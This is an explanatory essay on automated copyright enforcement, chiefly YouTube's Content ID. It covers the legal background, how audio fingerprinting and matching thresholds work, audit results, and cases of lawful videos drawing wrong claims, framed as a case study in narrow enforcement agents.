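# What automated copyright takedown systems show about giving an agent a narrow enforcement task

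## What automated takedown systems are and in what sense they pursue a goal

Automated takedown systems are programs that search websites for copies of protected music, film, text and code, and act on the copies they find, usually without a person reviewing the individual case. Despite the name, they don't always take the copy down. YouTube's Content ID compares each new video with a library of protected works. When it finds a likely copy, it can block the video, but it usually counts the video's viewers or sends its advertising revenue to whoever claims the work instead. Content ID produced about 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, an article on YouTube's transparency report.

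Automated takedown software is an early example of an enforcement agent, meaning a system or organisation that finds violations of a rule and acts on them for someone else. The task is narrow, the volume is enormous and the record goes back to 2007, so the software is a good case for studying what happens when a machine performs a single policing task for years.

### The parties, and what happens to one video

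The claimant is the person or company that asserts a right over a work, whether or not it holds that right. The uploader posted the video, page or code that the claim is about. The platform runs the website and is the intermediary between them. Many claimants hire an enforcement vendor, a firm that searches and makes claims for them.

Suppose someone uploads a six-minute wedding video in which a recent pop song plays during the first dance. The record label has already sent YouTube a reference file, a copy of the recording that the software compares with uploads. The label has also declared the countries where it holds rights and what it wants done when an upload matches. The outcome depends heavily on those declarations. *Platform Governance and Automated Enforcement*, a preliminary draft by Arnórsson, Bechtold and colleagues (2026), points out that YouTube does not even require the date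 on which the copyright expires.

When someone uploads the wedding video, Content ID reduces the soundtrack to a compact fingerprint and searches its library for a match. If it finds one, it attaches a claim, which is an assertion of rights under the platform's own rules, and carries out the label's instruction. According to YouTube's *How Content ID works*, the label can choose to block the video, monetise it by running ads (sometimes sharing the revenue with the uploader), or track its viewing figures. The instruction can vary by country, so the same video may carry ads in one country and be blocked in another. One song can also lead to two claims, because the composition and the recording are separate works in law and often belong to different companies.

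The uploader gets an email about the claim, which can be made without anyone at the label watching the video. She will find the claim under a menu that was called Copyright until August 2026, when it was renamed Claims and expanded to include privacy notices, according to Rijo (2026) in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, she can leave the claim alone, mute or replace the song, cut the segment, or in some cases share the revenue. If she thinks the claim is wrong, she can file a dispute, which the claimant decides because YouTube does not mediate. A claim usually doesn't affect her account. She gets a copyright strike only if the claimant submits a valid legal request for removal, which it may do if she disputes the claim without a good reason.

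YouTube gives direct access to Content ID only to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of material that users often upload. In 2025, 7,626 owners had access and 4,454 used it. Others can file requests through a public webform, use a weaker matching tool, or go through a distributor or vendor. TorrentFreak reports that the 4,454 active users accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on the site, or about 562,000 claims each on average. Most of these claims involve no human decision at the time they are made. The main exception is claims made with a manual tool that lets selected owners claim videos the matcher missed.

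### The law underneath

Copyright gives the author of an original work control over copying and certain other uses for a limited time. Copyright in a musical composition generally lasts for the composer's life plus 70 years, though older works follow different rules. Copyright in a US sound recording typically lasts 95 years from publication or 120 years from creation, whichever ends first. The work then enters the public domain, where anyone may use it. Some material is in the public domain from the start, including most footage that US government agencies such as NASA produce.

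Some uses of a copyrighted work don't require permission. In the United States the main exception is fair use, which can cover criticism, news reporting, teaching and research; other countries have similar exceptions, often called fair dealing. American courts weigh four factors, which the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the original work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on the market for it. Software can roughly measure the amount taken. Comparing two files cannot settle purpose or market effect, because these depend on what the video is for and whether people would watch it instead of the original.

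Platforms host all this under section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law of 1998. It offers them a safe harbour, meaning protection from damages for what their users post, on certain conditions. Under the text in the U.S. Code's *Title 17*, a hosting platform must not know of the infringing material, or must remove it promptly on finding out. It must take no direct financial benefit from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. It must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and it must respond promptly to takedown notices, which are legal demands to remove material. The notice procedure runs as follows:

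1. The claimant, or a vendor with authority to act, identifies the work and the offending material, signs, gives contact details and states a good faith belief that the use is unauthorised.
2. The platform promptly removes the material and tells the uploader.
3. The uploader may send a counter-notice, a legal reply stating that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification.
4. The platform forwards the counter-notice and restores the material after 10 to 14 business days, unless the claimant reports that it has gone to court.

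A claimant swears under penalty of perjury only to having authority to act for the owner, while an uploader who contests a removal must swear under the same penalty to a good faith belief that it was a mistake. The uploader must also provide a name, address and telephone number and accept the jurisdiction of a federal court. Anyone on either side who knowingly makes a material misrepresentation is liable for the resulting damages, though knowledge may be hard to prove when a program drafted the notice. A platform that removes lawful material in good faith and follows the steps above owes the uploader nothing.

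A Content ID claim is not part of this procedure unless the claimant escalates it to a formal notice. American law does not require Content ID, since a platform can keep its safe harbour without monitoring what users upload. By contrast, Article 17 of the EU's Digital Single Market Directive, as Arnórsson and colleagues summarise it, exempts a platform like YouTube from liability if it makes best efforts to obtain licences, uses state-of-the-art filtering, responds quickly to notices and prevents re-uploads. The directive also includes safeguards for lawful uploads.

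The legal pressure on American platforms has eased further. In *Cox v. Sony*, decided on 25 March 2026, the Supreme Court held that an internet provider is not liable merely because it serves the public knowing that some customers will infringe. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* concludes that copyright owners will generally find it harder to hold platforms liable for what their users do. Justice Sotomayor wrote that the majority's approach consigns the safe harbour "to obsolescence" (quoted in Goodwin's *Supreme Court Scales Back Copyright Contributory Liability for Online Services*, 2026). But the law firm Perkins Coie, in *Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Infringement Liability for Service Providers*, expects most providers to keep following the DMCA steps as an extra layer of protection.

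### Where Content ID came from

YouTube opened in 2005 and soon hosted a lot of television footage that belonged to others. Jawed Karim, one of its founders, wrote in March 2006 that the company had no legal duty to monitor uploads but "would benefit from preemptively removing content that is blatantly illegal". The media conglomerate Viacom sued YouTube on 13 March 2007. Both the quotation and the filing date come from FindLaw's *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc*, the text of a 2012 appeals court ruling. The case and a related class action concerned about 79,000 clips, and Viacom sought over $1 billion.

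The lawsuit was only one source of pressure to filter. Dilanchian's *beware of google bearing copyright tips* notes that Google, which had bought YouTube in 2006, licensed an audio filter from the company Audible Magic in February 2007, a month before Viacom sued. The video matcher that became part of Content ID followed in October 2007, while the suit was pending. Needle (2007), in *Can Google's Video ID System Secure YouTube?*, reported Google's claim that the tool went "above and beyond our legal responsibilities". The appeals court later largely agreed, holding that a platform loses its safe harbour for knowing about specific infringing items, not for a general awareness of piracy. It also revived Viacom's case, because internal emails suggested that the founders had known about particular clips.

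At the launch, Google said that "no technology can tell legal from infringing material" unless the owners help. Gigi Sohn, president of the digital rights group Public Knowledge, had stronger objections (Public Knowledge, 2007). She doubted that any automated process could judge fair use, and disliked letting a company block a video by ticking a box and leave the uploader to prove their case.

Most owners chose to monetise the videos they claimed instead of blocking them. King (2008), the YouTube product manager in charge, reported in *Making money on YouTube with Content ID* that the first 300 or so partners were monetising 90% of their claims. In 2025 the share was still over 90%. By the end of 2024 the system had paid rights holders more than $12 billion in advertising revenue.

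### False positives, proxy goals and side effects

A false positive is a finding of violation where there is none. YouTube gives an example in its copyright transparency report. A news channel supplied a reference file that contained NASA's public domain footage of a Mars rover, and Content ID then claimed other channels' videos that used the same footage, including NASA's own. The software had recognised the footage correctly, but the news channel had no right to it.

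A proxy goal is a measurable target that stands in for the real aim. In a takedown campaign, the number of links reported can stand in for the amount of piracy prevented, which is much harder to measure. Claimants and vendors reported billions of links to Google Search in 2025, and many were not in Google's index to begin with, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*, which attributes most of that year's surge to one vendor, Link-Busters. Reporting a link that isn't in the index raises the vendor's total but removes nothing that a searcher could have found. It is less clear whether any vendor files these reports to raise its total, since reporting everything may just be cheaper than checking.

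A side effect is a consequence that falls outside the target, so nothing in the task counts against it. For example, YouTube blocks any Short (its short vertical video format) that runs between one and three minutes and has an active Content ID claim, whatever action the claimant selected. Even a correct claim from a label that wanted only the advertising revenue therefore blocks the uploader's own pictures along with the label's song.

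### Who does the optimising

One reading to test against the record is that the matching software follows a rule rather than pursuing a goal too hard. It compares two patterns and, if they are similar enough, triggers an action that somebody chose in advance. It does not plan, so it never weighs blocking against tracking to see which works better, or looks for a way around an uploader's dispute. If optimising means choosing among options to get more of something, the optimisers are the engineers who set the match threshold, the claimants who pick the default action, and the companies that hire vendors and decide how to pay them.

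There is little evidence that claimants pay vendors by volume. Arnórsson and colleagues describe the firms that administer Content ID claims for smaller owners as typically taking a fee or a share of revenue. A revenue share rewards making more claims only when those claims earn money, so it gives no one a reason to report a link that is not there.

With that correction, the reading explains quite a lot. Claimants monetised about nine in ten claims in both 2008 and 2025, although the number of partners grew from hundreds to thousands, presumably because claimants still mostly wanted money. The Shorts rule also fits this reading. In October 2024 YouTube began to class new vertical videos of one to three minutes as Shorts. A match that might previously have produced an advert now produced a block, which required no improvement or fault in the matching.

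The reading also makes it harder to talk about a single goal of the system, which is probably good, because the parties want different things. YouTube wants to stay out of court and keep videos running, claimants want revenue or control, and the purposes of copyright law include leaving room for criticism and teaching. The $12 billion paid to owners is a respectable result if the aim is to pay them, but a poor one if the aim is to stop copying, since the system leaves most of the copies up. Anyone who complains that Content ID pursues a proxy therefore has to specify whose aim the proxy has replaced.

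This reading could mislead if it treats setting up a system as deciding on each claim it makes. The news channel may have claimed NASA's videos without anyone there deciding to do so. Someone delivered a reference file, and the system applied a standing instruction to every match. At 79 claims a second, people could not have weighed each one. Methods could even become optimised for claim counts without anyone planning it. If claimants kept dropping vendors with low counts, the surviving methods would look as though someone had designed them to maximise counts. This is a conjecture, but blaming individual choices alone would miss the possibility.

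Content ID does not choose its own methods, so its errors are evidence about narrow instructions, unreliable ownership data and preset penalties at scale, not about how an AI that plans its own actions would behave. If an AI agent did the vendor's job and could decide which sites to search, which legal tool to use and when to escalate, it would be making choices that people make now. The conduct of human claimants and vendors is a closer precedent for those choices.

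## How a matching system recognises a copied work

Content ID has to recognise a song after someone has compressed it, recorded it from a loudspeaker or talked over it. Comparing the files directly won't work, because a CD track and an MP3 of it sound the same but contain different data. Programmers often use a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file, to test whether two files are identical. That won't work either, because changing a single bit of the file gives a completely different code.

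*A Highly Robust Audio Fingerprinting System* (Haitsma and Kalker, 2002) explains why a matching system can't rely on similar recordings having identical fingerprints. Recording A can sound like B, and B like C, without A sounding like C. If similar recordings always had identical fingerprints, A and C would have identical fingerprints too. A matcher therefore has to measure how close two fingerprints are and apply a cut-off, which can be too strict or too loose. That paper and *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm* (Wang, 2003), which describes the song-recognition service Shazam, are the two founding accounts of how to do this.

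### From sound to fingerprint

Both designs start with a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each frequency over time. To make one, the software cuts the audio into short overlapping frames and runs a Fourier transform on each, which splits it into its component frequencies.

Haitsma and Kalker use frames of 0.37 seconds and start a new one every 11.6 milliseconds. They divide the range from 300 to 2,000 Hz, the most important for human hearing, into 33 bands. They then reduce each frame to 32 bits, one for each pair of neighbouring bands. If E(n, m) is the energy of band m in frame n, the bit for bands m and m+1 is 1 when

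[E(n, m) − E(n, m+1)] − [E(n−1, m) − E(n−1, m+1)] > 0

and 0 otherwise. In words, the bit records whether the energy difference between two neighbouring bands has risen since the previous frame. Turning up the volume multiplies all four terms by the same number, so it leaves the bit unchanged. A block of 256 successive frames lasts about three seconds and gives a fingerprint of 256 × 32 = 8,192 bits.

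To compare two blocks, the software calculates the share of bits that differ, called the bit error rate. It is 0 for identical blocks and about 0.5 for unrelated music, which agrees on half the bits by chance. Haitsma and Kalker took four excerpts, ranging from Carl Orff to AC/DC, and degraded each in 19 ways. The error rate was about 0.08 after ordinary MP3 compression, 0.06 to 0.11 after recording on analogue tape, and 0.25 to 0.32 after a mobile phone call with poor reception.

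Wang's method keeps only the peaks of the spectrogram, the points with more energy than their surroundings. Noise adds false peaks and hides some real ones, but the strongest usually survive. A single peak does little to identify a song, because many songs have a peak at the same frequency. The software therefore pairs each peak with several others nearby and turns each pair into a hash, a number that encodes the two frequencies and the time between them. A peak carries about 10 bits of information and a pair about 30, which makes the pair roughly a million times more specific. But pairing each peak with ten others also creates ten times as many entries for both the library and the clip, so the search is only about 10,000 times faster overall.

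### Finding the right song

A library of 10,000 five-minute songs contains about 250 million positions where a three-second clip might fit. Haitsma and Kalker estimated that checking them all would take a PC of the time about 20 minutes. They built an index that lists every position where each 32-bit code occurs. The software looks up the clip's 256 codes and makes a full comparison only at the positions it finds. This works as long as at least one code survives intact, and in one MP3 test 17 of the 256 did. The average search needed about 300 comparisons and took 1.5 milliseconds. For badly degraded audio, the software also looks up variants of each code made by flipping its least reliable bits.

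Wang also uses an index, but adds a check on timing. An unrelated song may share a few hashes with the clip by chance, but their timing will rarely match. Suppose a hash two seconds into the clip occurs 62 seconds into a song, and another hash five seconds into the clip occurs at 65 seconds. Both differences are 60 seconds, which suggests that the clip starts a minute into the song. The software calculates these differences for each candidate song and scores the song by how many agree. The test is selective enough to identify a heavily corrupted 15-second clip when only 1% or 2% of its hashes survive.

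The last step is to apply a threshold for accepting a match. Haitsma and Kalker accept a match when fewer than 35% of the bits differ. Wang collects the scores of wrong songs and sets the threshold at a score they seldom reach, for example in one search in 1,000 or 10,000.

### How often chance produces a match

Haitsma and Kalker derived a formula for the probability that two unrelated blocks pass the test:

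P = ½ · erfc( (1 − 2α) · √n / (3√2) )

Here n is the number of bits in a block and α is the threshold. The complementary error function, erfc, measures how much of a bell curve lies in its tails. The 3 corrects for the heavy overlap between successive frames, which makes their bits tend to repeat. If the bits were independent coin tosses, the error rate between unrelated blocks would have a standard deviation of 0.0055. In 100,000 random pairs of blocks, the measured standard deviation was 0.0148, almost three times as large.

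With n = 8,192 and α = 0.35, the expression in brackets is 0.3 × 90.5 / 4.24 = 6.4. Half of erfc(6.4) is about 7.1 × 10⁻²⁰, or one chance in 14 billion billion. (The paper prints 3.6 × 10⁻²⁰, about half of what its own formula gives, but the difference doesn't matter here.)

That is the probability for one comparison, and a large platform makes a great many. In its report for the second half of 2022, YouTube put uploads at more than 500 hours of video a minute, or about 315 billion three-second blocks a year. Suppose the library holds 100 million five-minute recordings, though the true figure may be very different. The 300 comparisons per search then scale up to 3 million per block, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ a year. With a false-match probability of 7.1 × 10⁻²⁰ per comparison, that gives 0.07 false matches a year, or one every 15 years.

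This estimate is slightly too optimistic, because a position found through the index already agrees with the clip on one code and is more likely than a random position to pass. As an upper limit, if the software compared every block with every position in the library, it would make about 7.9 × 10²³ comparisons and produce about 56,000 false matches a year, or one for every 45,000 of the 2.5 billion claims. Requiring six seconds of matching audio instead of three would reduce this figure to practically zero.

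The formula is weak because it relies on a bell curve that Haitsma and Kalker extended far beyond their data. Their sample of 100,000 pairs was too small to measure directly a false-match rate of one in 10²⁰. The curve fitted well near the middle, but a few pairs with error rates below 0.45 deviated from it. Haitsma and Kalker attributed this to having too few observations.

A bigger limitation is that the formula treats recordings as random bit strings, so it covers only unrelated audio. When users reported false positives to Shazam, Wang often found that the software had correctly detected a sample or a case of plagiarism. Some sounds, such as steady rain, also have too little structure to tell apart, and YouTube lists indistinct sound effects and nature sounds among the reference files that cause invalid claims.

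Tests of the real system also suggest that chance causes few of the wrong matches. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 4,000 clips of commercial recordings, and Content ID claimed 2,186 of them. It apparently named the wrong work in 45 of those claims, or 2.1%, and the right one in the rest. That rate is nearly a thousand times the upper limit worked out above for chance matches. Some of the 45 may not be matching errors, because the researchers could see only the label attached to each claim, and a correct match to a mislabelled reference file would look the same.

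### Moving the threshold

Chance matches are rare because the threshold is strict, and loosening it slightly would make them no longer rare. The table gives the formula's results for other thresholds, using the same assumed library and the indexed search. Its last column shows how many of the four excerpts sent over a bad phone connection would still pass.

| Share of bits allowed to differ | Chance that two unrelated blocks match | False matches a year | Bad phone excerpts that pass |
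|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵¹ | practically none | 1 of 4 |
| 0.30 | 7.8 × 10⁻³⁴ | practically none | 2 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 7.1 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.07 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.40 | 8.0 × 10⁻¹⁰ | about 760 million | 4 of 4 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.35 to 0.30 would miss half of these damaged copies and prevent almost no false matches. Raising it to 0.40 would produce a huge number of false matches without catching any more of these excerpts, since all four already pass. So 0.35 looks like a good choice for this method and a library of this size. A larger library would need a lower threshold, because every search would include more wrong songs.

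The right threshold also depends on how much harm a false match does. Wang treats the false positive rate as a design choice to suit the application. A Shazam user who gets a false match sees the wrong song title. One of Wang's example rates is one false match in 10,000 searches. At that rate, a platform that searched each 15-second stretch of YouTube's uploads once would make about 6 million false matches a year. Each could cost the uploader advertising revenue or block the video, and the uploader would have to notice and dispute the match.

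A missed copy costs the claimant, usually in advertising revenue that the system would have redirected. Research has shown that people can evade matchers of this kind, so no threshold will catch every copy. YouTube sets the threshold but isn't directly harmed by missed copies or false matches, although it presumably loses goodwill if claimants or uploaders suffer too many errors.

YouTube softens this trade-off by putting uncertain Content ID matches in a queue, where a claim takes effect only after manual review. In effect there are two thresholds, with automatic claims above the higher one and human review between the two. But YouTube expects the copyright owners who use Content ID to review the queue, so the party that would gain from a claim decides the doubtful matches.

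### What is public about Content ID's matcher

YouTube doesn't publish the algorithm it runs today, so the public evidence is mostly old research, patents and outside tests like the one by Arnórsson and colleagues. In 2007, Google Research's *Hear here a sample of audio processing at Google* presented two approaches to recognising audio, one borrowed from computer vision and the other from speech recognition. Arnórsson and colleagues consider the speech recognition approach similar to the technology underlying Content ID.

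The speech-recognition method comes from Weinstein and Moreno's *Music Identification with Weighted Finite-State Transducers*. Their software sorts short segments of music into groups of similar sounds, called music phones by analogy with the phonemes of speech. It then represents each song as a sequence of music phones, more than 1,700 on average, and identifies a clip by finding its shorter sequence within a song's. To make the search fast, they merge all the songs into a finite-state transducer, a network in which each path represents a sequence of music phones and leads to a song's identity. For about 15,000 songs, the network needed some 60 million links, while a plain list of every possible excerpt could have run to 43 billion entries.

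The method identified the right song for 99.5% of ten-second clips, all taken from songs in its library of 15,455. In a separate test, it distinguished clips of library songs from clips of other songs with 96.4% accuracy. The second result matters more for enforcement, because an uploader's original tune should match nothing. An error rate of 3.6% would be far too high for a system that makes claims automatically. A deployed version would need a stricter matching threshold, which would cause it to miss more copies.

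### Recordings, melodies and near-identical performances

The matching described so far identifies a particular recording. That is no use to a songwriter whose song someone else performs, since a cover version is a new recording of the same composition. Wang did not expect Shazam's method to recognise live performances either. (It did appear to recognise a few artists in concert, and Wang thought it more plausible that they were lip-synching than that their timing was accurate to the millisecond.)

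Content ID therefore also matches melodies. Google's patent on the idea is *Media rights management using melody identification* (King, Salem and colleagues, 2015). Arnórsson and colleagues describe a design in which the software first looks for a matching recording (Audio ID) and, if it finds none, compares melodies (Melody ID). The songwriter's side can also be paid when a recording matches, because publishers can link their compositions to particular recordings.

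Melody matching is harder because the software has to ignore most of what distinguishes one recording from another. A cover may differ from the original in key, speed and instruments. *The Intervalgram*, a 2012 paper by the Google researchers Walters, Ross and Lyon, describes a fingerprint designed for this. The fingerprint treats the same note in different octaves as one pitch and measures each pitch relative to a prominent one nearby, so changing the key makes little difference. It averages the notes over time slots that get wider further from the centre of a 26-second window, so it tolerates moderate changes in tempo.

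Walters and colleagues tested their system on 80 pairs of recordings, each pair sharing a composition, and it found the right partner for 43 of the 80, or 53.8%. The test was small and the task differs from Weinstein and Moreno's, but the result is far below their 99.5%. Walters and colleagues concluded that fully automatic cover detection needs an extremely low rate of false matches, and that designers should find as many covers as they can within that limit. They reported that a larger version still found many covers when tuned for less than 1% false matches, though they had no public dataset on which to measure how many it missed.

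Simple music makes the problem worse, presumably because many pieces share the same few notes or chords. *Methods, Systems, and Media for Rights Management of Embedded Sound Recordings* (2022), a patent application that reuses much of the wording of Google's melody patent, proposes a neural network that groups recordings of the same composition and is trained to give simple music a weaker fingerprint. The application doesn't prove that anyone uses the method, but it suggests that simple tunes were still a known difficulty.

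Classical music poses the opposite problem. Two orchestras playing from the same score produce nearly the same notes in the same order, but the software must tell their recordings apart because different people may own them. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 790 classical recordings and received 417 claims. Of these, 92.6% named the right composition, but all 417 named the wrong recording. For example, Content ID identified a 1960s performance of a Bach suite as a 2010 recording by another artist. Audio ID, the step meant to identify a specific recording, produced 295 of the claims.

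This seems to conflict with Wang's report that Shazam could pick the correct version from performances that people can barely tell apart. Perhaps Wang was describing a search in which the correct recording is in the library. If it is missing, a matcher that tolerates small acoustic differences may return the closest performance it has. Weinstein and Moreno count such tolerance as an advantage of their method, and it does help when the differences come from a noisy copy. Mislabelled reference files could also account for some of the errors. Arnórsson and colleagues could not listen to the reference files, so they could not tell how much each cause contributed.

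### From a match to a claim

Once a match passes the threshold, Content ID carries out the claimant's standing instruction without requiring anyone to review the video. YouTube checks for likely claims during the upload, so uploaders may get a warning and can edit the video or file a dispute before publishing.

A match shows only that two files are alike, so a correct match can still lead to a wrong copyright claim, as happened with NASA's footage.

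An error in a reference file can also affect many videos at once, whereas chance collisions would affect unrelated videos one at a time. According to YouTube, a mistaken request through its public removal form affects one video or a handful, while a single bad reference file can affect thousands. Every upload that contains the same material is liable to match the bad file, and a more accurate matcher would find more of those uploads.

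## Why a correct match can still be a wrong claim

A copyright claim is correct only if three things are true. The upload has to contain the claimed work, the claimant has to own the relevant right in the country where people are watching, and the use has to be one that needs permission. Content ID tests only the first. It relies on the claimant's declaration of ownership and does not check whether the use needs permission.

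YouTube tells uploaders in its help page on fair use that an automated system can't decide whether a use is fair, because only courts can, case by case. To address ownership, YouTube's *Content eligible for Content ID* requires claimants to hold exclusive rights to the material in a reference file for every territory where they claim ownership. The rules bar public domain recordings, clips the claimant borrowed under fair use, and anything under a Creative Commons licence, which lets the public reuse a work free of charge. An older copy of the page also makes claimants responsible for avoiding claims that "interfere with authorized uses".

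The party responsible for judging ownership and lawful use is the one that stands to collect the money, and it usually decides once for a whole catalogue, before the uploader has made the video.

Matching accuracy and enforcement accuracy can differ widely. Matching accuracy is how often the system names the right work when it reports a match. Enforcement accuracy is how often it makes a claim if the claimant is entitled to one and makes none otherwise. Both over-enforcement (acting against lawful material) and under-enforcement (failing to act against unlawful material) reduce enforcement accuracy.

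### An audit with uploads of known status

YouTube publishes how many claims it processes, but nobody can work out from that how many it should have processed. To measure enforcement accuracy, an outsider needs uploads whose legal status is already known. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, the abstract of a 2025 conference talk, describe how they made their own. They uploaded several thousand videos to YouTube in private mode and recorded which ones Content ID claimed. It claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone, and missed 45% of the videos it should have claimed. (Boston University's *Platform Strategy 2026* (2026), a conference programme, lists Catherine Tucker as a fourth author of the later version.)

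The over-enforcement figure comes from freely licensed recordings of public domain classical music, which anyone may use, so it shouldn't be read as a rate for YouTube as a whole. These recordings are among the hardest lawful uploads for a matching system because performances of the same score are hard to tell apart. A video of someone talking in their kitchen will almost never resemble a reference file. Arnórsson and colleagues later reported 417 claims on 790 classical recordings, or 53%, so the rate also seems to depend on the sample or the method of counting.

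In the audit, Content ID claimed 55% of the recordings it should have claimed and 45% of those it should not have, so within the test a claim was poor evidence of infringement. The share of claims that are wrong also depends on the mix of uploads. Suppose that 1,000 uploads consist of 950 commercial recordings used without permission and 50 free classical recordings. At the audit's rates, Content ID would claim about 523 of the commercial recordings and 23 of the classical ones, so about 4% of its claims would be wrong. With 500 of each, it would claim 275 commercial recordings and 225 classical ones, and 45% of its claims would be wrong. The real mix on YouTube isn't public, so the audit isn't enough to estimate how many of the 2.5 billion claims made in 2025 were mistakes.

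Content ID missed the commercial recordings more often than it misidentified them. Arnórsson and colleagues uploaded 4,000 commercial clips, and 1,814 drew no claim. Nearly all the claims that Content ID did make named the right work, so anyone who looked only at the claims would have concluded that the system was nearly perfect.

Bechtold and colleagues attribute the over-enforcement to copyright trolls, who claim rights they don't have. Trolls may be part of the explanation, but honest claimants could produce many of the same errors. Every claim on the later set of classical uploads named the wrong recording. If a label has its own recording of a Bach suite in the library, a loose match to somebody else's performance will produce that kind of claim without any bad faith.

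The audit's videos were private, so owners presumably couldn't have found them with the manual claiming tool. The 45% that Content ID missed therefore reflects only automatic enforcement. Owners may catch some of the same copies by hand when the videos are public.

### How lawful videos attract claims

The audit gives rates for one kind of music, but individual cases show more clearly what goes wrong. Four causes recur, and they need different fixes.

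**Someone else's material in the reference file.** About an hour after landing its Curiosity rover on Mars in August 2012, NASA posted a 13-minute excerpt of its livestream on YouTube. Vice's *NASA's Mars Rover Crashed Into a DMCA Takedown* describes how a reporter returned to the page after ten minutes and found a notice that Scripps Local News had blocked the video on copyright grounds. Scripps, which owns television stations, had used NASA's public domain pictures in its broadcasts. According to Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study*, once Scripps uploaded its own footage, Content ID found the same pictures on NASA's channel.

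Scripps apologised, called the claim a mistake and said it had adjusted its workflow. The video was back within hours. But Bob Jacobs, a NASA communications official, told Vice that such claims arrived about once a month, and more often on popular videos. That April, Scripps had claimed a NASA video of a Space Shuttle riding on a Boeing 747. Techdirt also reports a later claim by National Geographic, which had used NASA recordings in its own production.

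Broadcasters are especially prone to this error because their programmes contain a lot of other people's material, which somebody would have to cut from the reference file or mark. In 2019, hundreds of videos of the game Beat Saber drew claims after a segment on *The Tonight Show*. Techdirt's *YouTube Copyright Filters Suck* (2019) notes that neither the game's developers nor the broadcaster, NBC, was trying to remove them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, describes people who licensed a piece of music, or used a free one, and then drew a claim because another work in the database also contained it. A claimant can also supply such a file deliberately, and the software will treat it the same way.

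**A public domain work.** In September 2018 the pianist James Rhodes posted a video on Facebook of himself playing part of Bach's first Partita. Facebook, which has a matching system called Rights Manager, muted the video because Sony Music claimed 47 seconds of it. Rhodes replied that the performance was his own and that Bach had been dead for 300 years. Six days after posting the video, he announced that Sony had rejected his dispute, according to The Next Web's *Copyright takedown notices are completely baroque*. He got the sound back after complaining on Twitter and emailing the heads of Sony Classical. In *Sony Finally Admits It Doesn't Own Bach*, EFF says it suspects that a program, or a person acting just as mechanically, handled the claim, but that it doesn't know Sony's process.

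*Sony are hassling Youtube users* (Lebrecht, 2017) reports a similar, earlier case on YouTube. The pianist Valentina Lisitsa complained that Sony had matched 90 seconds of her playing to Glenn Gould's recording of Bach's second Partita and blocked her video in 244 countries.

In Lisitsa's case, and probably in Rhodes's, the software found the right composition but the wrong recording. For a recent pop song that might not matter much, because the songwriter's publisher has a right to claim a cover version. Nobody has such a right over Bach's music, so a label can own only its particular recording. US law limits that right to the recorded sounds themselves, so a pianist who plays the same notes does not infringe it, however similar the result.

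This affects classical musicians more than most because so much of what they play is old. In *Algorithmic (In)Tolerance*, Berkowitz (2023) used Beethoven's music to test YouTube's and Facebook's filters. Berkowitz counts the time musicians spend challenging claims and the income they may lose among the harms.

Sebastian Tomczak, a music technologist in Australia, uploaded ten hours of white noise in 2015. White noise is a steady hiss containing all frequencies at equal intensity, and Tomczak made his with a noise generator, according to The Next Web. Nobody owns that sound, but by January 2018 the video had five copyright claims. EFF's *Ten Hours of Static Gets Five Copyright Notices* reports that one company had matched the video to two white noise videos of its own. Google dropped the claims, which Tomczak attributed to the publicity.

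Owning a recording of white noise doesn't give a company rights to white noise in general. It is unclear why the software matched these videos. Two separately generated stretches of white noise differ in nearly all their details, and the bit-by-bit comparison that Haitsma and Kalker designed should tell them apart. A method that sorts sounds into broad groups, like Weinstein and Moreno's, might put all steady hiss into one group. Some of the claimed noise may also have come from the same generator or a repeated sample. In any case, a more discriminating matcher could fix this kind of error, but it would not help in NASA's case.

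All five claimants chose to run ads on the video. Grosse Ruse-Khan's *Automated Copyright Enforcement Online* traces the general move from blocking videos to monetising them. Viewers don't notice a wrong claim when the claimant runs ads on a video instead of blocking it.

**Lawful quotation.** In May 2019 a centre at New York University's law school held a panel on how experts prove that one song has copied another. The speakers, the two musicologists who had testified for opposing sides in the lawsuit over the song "Blurred Lines", played short clips to illustrate their analysis. Weinberg (2020), writing for the centre, reports that Content ID claimed several of the clips in the recording of the panel. The centre disputed the claims as fair use, and Universal Music Group rejected the dispute on multiple songs.

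A perfect matcher would still have made these claims, because the songs were in the video. The dispute was entirely about whether a law school may play a few seconds of a song to discuss it, not about who owned the songs. No court ruled on this, but teaching and commentary are standard examples of fair use. The centre hesitated to go further because losing could have led to copyright strikes and put the law school's whole channel at risk. It contacted YouTube privately and learned some weeks later that the claims were gone. Weinberg doubts that an ordinary uploader could have done the same.

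YouTube offers claimants a crude substitute for judging how a clip is used. According to an early YouTube blog post, they can set policies based on the clip's length or its share of the video. A label might block videos with more than a minute of a song and leave shorter clips alone. The amount taken is one of the four fair use factors, so the setting isn't arbitrary. But it treats ten seconds of a song in a lecture the same as ten seconds in an advertisement, and claimants don't have to exempt short clips.

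### Rights that stop at a border

A claim of ownership can also be valid in one country and invalid in another. Ulrich Kaiser, a German music professor, posted a video about a project to put copyright-free recordings online, with some of the music playing in the background. A claim arrived in less than three minutes. TorrentFreak's *YouTube’s Content-ID Flags Music Prof’s Public Domain Beethoven and Wagner Uploads* explains that the recording, of a piece by the 17th-century composer Biber, first came out in 1962 and was in the public domain in Germany. YouTube restored the video quickly after Kaiser disputed the claim. He then opened a test account for more such recordings and soon received claims on music by Bartók, Schubert, Puccini and Wagner.

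The claimant may well have owned the Biber recording somewhere. In the United States, a recording first published in 1962 is generally protected until February 2067. A claim on such a recording can be valid for a viewer in Chicago but invalid for one in Munich watching the same video. Copyright terms for compositions also vary by country. Bartók died in 1945, so his music entered the public domain in Germany in 2016, but some of his later works are still under copyright in the United States.

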